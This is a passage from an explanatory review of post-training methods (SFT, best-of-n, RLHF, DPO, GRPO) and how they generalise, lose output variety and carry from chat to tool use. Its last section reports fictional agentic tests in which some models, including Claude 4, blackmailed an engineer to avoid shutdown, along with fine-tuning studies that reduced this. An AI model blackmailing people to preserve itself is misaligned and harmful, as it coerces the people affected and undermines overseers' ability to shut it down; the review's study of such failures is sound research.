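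In a long conversation, the model's own earlier messages become part of its prompt. A demonstration usually continues a conversation that has gone well, so imitation gives a model little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, and preference training on single replies gives it little more. If a model handles each turn acceptably 99% of the time and its failures are independent, it has a 90% chance of getting through 10 turns without a failure, but only a 37% chance of getting through 100. None of these comparisons of training methods covers long conversations. The hardest prompts that Kirk and colleagues used contain multi-step instructions, but each is a single message.

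Finally, a model with tools can send emails, edit files and run programs. A harmful action can come with a polite message, and comparisons between chat replies contain no actions to judge. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when Anthropic trained a model mostly on chat data, although it would also use tools.

### Imitation, best-of-n and RLHF on unfamiliar prompts

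Kirk and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA model. For summarisation, they fine-tuned it on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. They used the reward model both to pick the best of 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model and to train that model further with PPO.

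The instruction-following experiments used existing models that a research project called AlpacaFarm had trained from the same base model. AlpacaFarm trained its SFT model to imitate OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and its reward model on people's comparisons of the SFT model's responses.

The tests gave each model both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. For the summarisation models, the familiar prompts were Reddit posts and the unfamiliar ones were news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For the instruction-following models, the unfamiliar prompts came from AlpacaEval, which mixes prompts from public datasets, and from a harder set in which each prompt has several linked steps, such as summarising the Cold War's history, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today. GPT-4 compared each response with a reference response, and a model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which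 GPT-4 preferred its response.

| Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts | Win rates on unfamiliar prompts, best first | Fall from familiar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | News articles | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | Similar for all three |
| AlpacaFarm instructions | AlpacaEval | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Similar for all three |
| AlpacaFarm instructions | Several linked steps | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Much smaller for RLHF |

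"Generalises better" can mean scoring higher on unfamiliar prompts or losing less when moving to them from familiar ones. RLHF always scored higher than SFT on the unfamiliar prompts, which is what a developer choosing between them cares about. But it had also scored higher on the familiar prompts, and in two of the three tests its score fell by about as much as SFT's, so it mostly kept a lead it already had. Its lead clearly grew only on the prompts with several steps.

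When GPT-4 compared the models' responses with each other instead of with a reference, both RLHF and best-of-16 beat SFT about 3.5 percentage points more often on AlpacaEval than on the familiar instructions. RLHF and best-of-16 may therefore generalise slightly better than SFT, although the comparison with a reference did not show this.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that best-of-16 lost ground on news summaries because it can only choose among summaries that the SFT model writes, and those were worse. The reward model itself may hardly have got worse. It predicted people's choices 75.8% of the time on Reddit summaries and 71.6% on news summaries, but people also agree with each other less about news summaries, about 66% of the time compared with 70%.

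A repeat of the summarisation experiment used OPT, another family of Meta models, in five sizes. The models were trained on one part of the Reddit data and tested on the rest, for example trained on short posts and tested on long ones. At the largest size, 6.7 billion parameters, best-of-n again came first, RLHF second and SFT third. A reward model trained on the full dataset scored the summaries, so these tests share some of the weaknesses of the methods being tested.

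The case for RLHF has some gaps. As with InstructGPT, the RLHF models had learned from more human data than the SFT models, and they tend to write longer responses, which GPT-4 may have favoured. The researchers' small check against human judges is also less reassuring than they suggest. On 25 news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT model's 8% of the time. Human judges of the same summaries preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time. The sample is too small to refute the main result, but it doesn't support it either.

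Kirk and colleagues don't test why RLHF might carry over better, but they mention two possible explanations. One is Goldberg's argument that imitation teaches a model to assert things it hasn't learned. The other comes from research on simpler systems, where training a policy on the situations its own actions lead to often works better than pure imitation, because those situations include ones the expert never demonstrated.

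### Adding examples from the new subject

Kirk and colleagues did not train their models on news. A developer who expects users to ask about the news would add news to the training data, and doing so can matter as much as the choice of training method.

Karouzos and colleagues also moved from Reddit posts to news articles, using Llama 3.1 8B. Besides the methods already described, they tried KTO, which trains on responses individually labelled desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged each summary against the one published with the article.

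| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Win rate on news articles |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 16.0% |
| SFT on Reddit | 36.1% |
| SFT on Reddit, then KTO on Reddit | 51.1% |
| SFT on Reddit, then GRPO with a reward model trained on Reddit | 58.8% |
| SFT on Reddit and news | 57.3% |
| SFT on a larger model's news summaries | 83.4% |

Reinforcement learning against a reward model raised the win rate on news by more than 20 points without using any news articles, consistent with Kirk and colleagues' findings. But imitation did almost as well once the demonstrations included news. The last row shows the most striking result, though the judge may partly explain it, since a language model may rate another language model's prose above a newspaper's highlights. Karouzos and colleagues checked the judge against people's evaluations, but on a different task.

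Preference training didn't carry over well when models learned to answer questions from an engineering forum and were tested on a cooking forum. An Olmo 3 model trained only to imitate the engineering answers won 64.4% of the time on cooking questions. Adding DPO on engineering comparisons lowered this to 56.7%, and adding GRPO instead lowered it to 58.3%. Both results are close to the base model's 57.3%. People on an engineering forum may well reward qualities that don't make for a good cooking answer.

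RLHF has an advantage on unfamiliar subjects in some experiments, but not reliably. The advantage presumably depends on whether the same qualities make a response good in both the training subject and the new one. For example, summaries of posts and of articles both have to be accurate and short, and the reward model that Kirk and colleagues trained judged both quite well.

### Less varied responses

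Preference training can also make a model's responses more alike. This is a problem for a user who asks for ten story ideas, though not for one who wants a single correct summary. The similarity also makes best-of-n and rejection sampling less useful, because the best of 16 nearly identical responses is barely better than the others.

The formula for the ideal policy predicts some loss of variety. In the earlier example with three responses, two samples from the reference model match 38% of the time. With β = 0.5, the ideal policy gives the best response 80% of the time, and two samples from it match 67% of the time. Training by imitation doesn't favor the best response, so it can keep the variety in the demonstrations.

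To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues had each model write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. They counted distinct words and phrases. They also compared meanings by using a neural network to turn each summary into a vector, then averaging how far apart the vectors were. An average of zero means that all the summaries have the same meaning.

For the largest OPT model, the average difference in meaning was 0.45 after SFT and 0.06 after RLHF. The score for distinct wording fell from 0.79 to 0.07, so the 16 summaries must have been nearly identical. Summaries from the smaller OPT models also lost most of their variety, and the LLaMA models showed the same pattern.

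Kirk and colleagues also took one summary of each post and measured how much these summaries differed from each other. People had suspected that RLHF pushes a model towards one style or topic whatever the prompt, and the researchers regard their results as the first rigorous evidence of this. But the effect was small, and for the largest OPT model, the difference in meaning was 0.73 after both SFT and RLHF.

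These results come only from summarisation. Initial tests on the instruction-following models showed no meaningful difference, perhaps because the measures work best on short texts. Kirk and colleagues also tried increasing the KL penalty, but this made the summaries less varied and generally worse.

A newer study, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), traces most of the loss of variety in one model to imitation. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through each stage of training. They collected 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics and stories, and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained.

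| Olmo 3 model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | 93% |

Think lost 62% of the base model's variety during SFT and hardly any afterwards. Instruct lost 38% during SFT and another 23 percentage points during DPO. Both were trained with the same methods in the same order, so the methods alone can't explain why the losses came at different stages.

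Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think's narrowness comes from its training data. Its demonstrations came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's came from more sources. DeepSeek-R1 had been through reinforcement learning, so Think may have picked up some of its narrowness from a model that had already lost variety.

Instruct isn't independent of Think, however, because its fine-tuning started from Think after SFT had cut Think's variety to 38% of the base model's level. Fine-tuning on the broader data raised that to 62%. This is good evidence that imitation can restore variety as well as remove it, though part of the recovery could come from retraining a narrow model on something new.

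DPO's effect also depended on the training before it. DPO removed about 37% of the variety remaining in Instruct, but only about 11% of the variety remaining in Think. The preference comparisons used for DPO also differed, since Instruct's included longer conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model.

None of this contradicts the results for RLHF, because Olmo 3's training used no separate reward model trained on human comparisons. RL-Zero's 93% shows that reinforcement learning needn't destroy variety, but its rewards were very different from predictions of what people like. On story prompts, RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but a judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time. The judge preferred Think's and Instruct's stories more than 97% of the time, although their variety had fallen by 63%.

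Losing variety does no harm when the lost responses were wrong. For example, a base model's answers to an arithmetic problem may vary mainly because many are wrong. When the researchers looked only at correct responses, 83% of the fall in variety remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems. Most of the fall on the programming problems therefore came from getting rid of mistakes.

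In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) count only the variety among usable outputs. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks, collected 32 programs for each task, and counted the programs that ran without errors and did something different from the others. Suppose one model writes 10 working programs, 9 of them distinct, and another writes 24, 15 of them distinct. The second model repeats itself more but gives the user more distinct working programs to choose from.

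In experiments, the working programs written by preference-trained models were more repetitive than those written by SFT models. But preference-trained models wrote so many more working programs that they still produced a larger number of distinct ones. Results were similar for creative writing, where a language model judged the quality of the stories and how much their themes overlapped.

The improvement in programming was much clearer after reinforcement learning than after DPO alone, where it wasn't statistically significant. The reinforcement learning result comes from Tülu 3 models, whose last training stage used verifiable rewards, so it may not hold for RLHF. Even so, the model with the most varied output won't necessarily produce the most usable programs.

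### The claim that imitation memorises

A 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues is the source of the slogan "SFT memorises, RL generalises". One of their tasks was a card game in which the model had to use four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but had other values in some of the tests. Models trained by imitation did well under the original rule but badly under the new ones. Models that went on to reinforcement learning did much better under the new rules.

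In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failure and looked for its cause. Suppose the cards are a jack, a 10 and two 2s, and the target is 24. If a jack counts as 10, the answer is 10 + 10 + 2 + 2. If the prompt says a jack counts as 5, that sum is only 19, and a correct answer is 10 + 2 × (5 + 2). The models still counted the jack as 10. Every training prompt had stated the same rule, so the models could produce correct answers in training without using that part of the prompt.

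The researchers tested this explanation on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. They told a model to write 1 for up, 2 for down and so on, but secretly accepted only the words it had learned in training. Its success rate stayed close to normal, so the model could still solve the puzzles and was ignoring the new instructions.

Lin and colleagues fixed this by varying the instructions during training. For each Sokoban example, they replaced the names of the four directions with random words and defined those words in the prompt. Imitation then worked well with unseen instructions and almost as well as before with the original ones. It still failed on harder puzzles with larger grids or more boxes, until the demonstrations also included the reasoning behind each move. With both changes, imitation matched or beat reinforcement learning.

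Hou and colleagues object instead that earlier comparisons gave reinforcement learning far more responses to learn from. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on mathematics and 12 sets of other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitation raised mathematics scores about as much but carried over less well to the other tasks. However, imitation used one correct response per problem, while reinforcement learning sampled eight.

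They then gave imitation more:

- About 39,000 responses, as many as reinforcement learning had got right. This brought the score on other tasks close to the reinforcement learning result.
- About 138,000 responses, as many as reinforcement learning had sampled in total. This matched the reinforcement learning result, although about 98,000 of the responses had the wrong final answer.

Imitating wrong answers can help, possibly because a solution can contain many correct steps before a mistake. The researchers also labelled the methods used in each solution and found that bigger datasets contained more of the rare ones, which then solved more of the unfamiliar problems. A separate check suggested that the extra responses mattered, not just the extra computing.

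Both replies rely partly on reinforcement learning, the method they are meant to rival. Lin and colleagues took their worked reasoning from a Qwen model already trained with reinforcement learning on each task. Hou and colleagues beat reinforcement learning with a dataset in which 90% of the responses came from a model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model. The experiments show that a model can pick up general skills by imitating the right examples, but not that a developer could have skipped reinforcement learning, which produced many of those examples.

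Some of the measured gap may also come from the form of the answers rather than from reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the model that imitated only the larger Qwen model scored 1.1%, and reinforcement learning raised the score to 45.7%. Guessing would score about 10%, so the first model was probably giving answers in a form that the marking program didn't recognise.

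The original paper and both replies use tasks where a program can check success, and none trains on human comparisons. Their results are therefore limited evidence about preference alignment. In the card game, the reward is correct for every hand the model tries, so reinforcement learning can safely explore. A reward model's score is not guaranteed to be correct. Even if reinforcement learning generalises well from perfect rewards, it could still generalise badly from human preferences.

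The replies suggest that a model may learn to ignore any part of the prompt that never changes in training. This probably applies to both kinds of training. A set of comparisons could have the same fault as the card game demonstrations if, for example, every prompt came from a user who wanted a long, friendly reply.

### From chat to tools

Moving from chat to tool use is a larger change for a model than a new rule in a card game. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests where they used tools. In one test, the model had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and some models did, including Claude 4, Anthropic's newest model family at the time.

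Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes: Anthropic's training for good behaviour rewarded the wrong thing, other parts of training had a bad side effect, or the training did not cover such situations. They now think the third was largely responsible. The vast majority of the data used to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary RLHF data from chats without tool use. This had been enough for models used mostly for chat.

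As evidence, they note that behaviour on these tests kept improving during reinforcement learning, which counts against the idea that the rewards caused the problem. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI system in the story had another name, as one would expect if the good behaviour was partly tied to the familiar chat character.

To reduce bad behaviour, Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of similar situations, in which the assistant had a chance to do something unethical and didn't take it. The rate of bad behaviour over three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the examples with the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well. They believe the reward model was poor at identifying good behaviour in these situations. If so, training a policy to maximise its scores would have had the same weakness.

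The rate fell much further, to about 3%, when the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But a model trained on situations so close to the test may learn little about how to behave in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such examples and almost never chose blackmail, yet it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

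The right chat data did carry over. In another dataset, the user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice without using tools. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced bad behaviour as much as 85 million tokens of situations resembling the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. Response quality mattered too. A final rewrite had brought the responses closer to Anthropic's written principles for Claude, and without this step the rate of bad behaviour was 19%.

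Chat training can affect how a model acts with tools, but Anthropic's ordinary chat training hadn't done so reliably. Because the successful dataset used imitation, it is hard to argue that imitation caused the earlier failure or that preference training avoids it. Kutasov and colleagues used imitation for most of these experiments because it was quicker, and they report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts with suitable rewards.

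They also changed the reinforcement learning itself by adding descriptions of tools that the assistant could call to the existing harmlessness chat exercises, and by varying the standing instructions. The users' requests stayed the same and the tools didn't help with them, but bad behaviour in the tests with tools still fell substantially. As in the Sokoban result, varying a part of the prompt that had been constant made the training carry over further.

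In these tests, a developer measured a few kinds of serious misconduct by its own models in invented situations. They do not show whether preference training makes an agent better at ordinary work that lasts for hours. To find out, a developer would have to compare agents trained on judgements of chat replies with agents trained on judgements of whole tasks. Long tasks would be hard to judge, because a judge might have to check hundreds of actions, and the readers that Wen and colleagues recruited often accepted wrong answers about a single passage.

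A model that does well on known tests can still fail elsewhere. Anthropic had reported progress on the original blackmail tests, but in a follow-up it ran models through a wide range of simulated deployments where an agent's mistakes could plausibly cause harm, and again found concerning behaviour.
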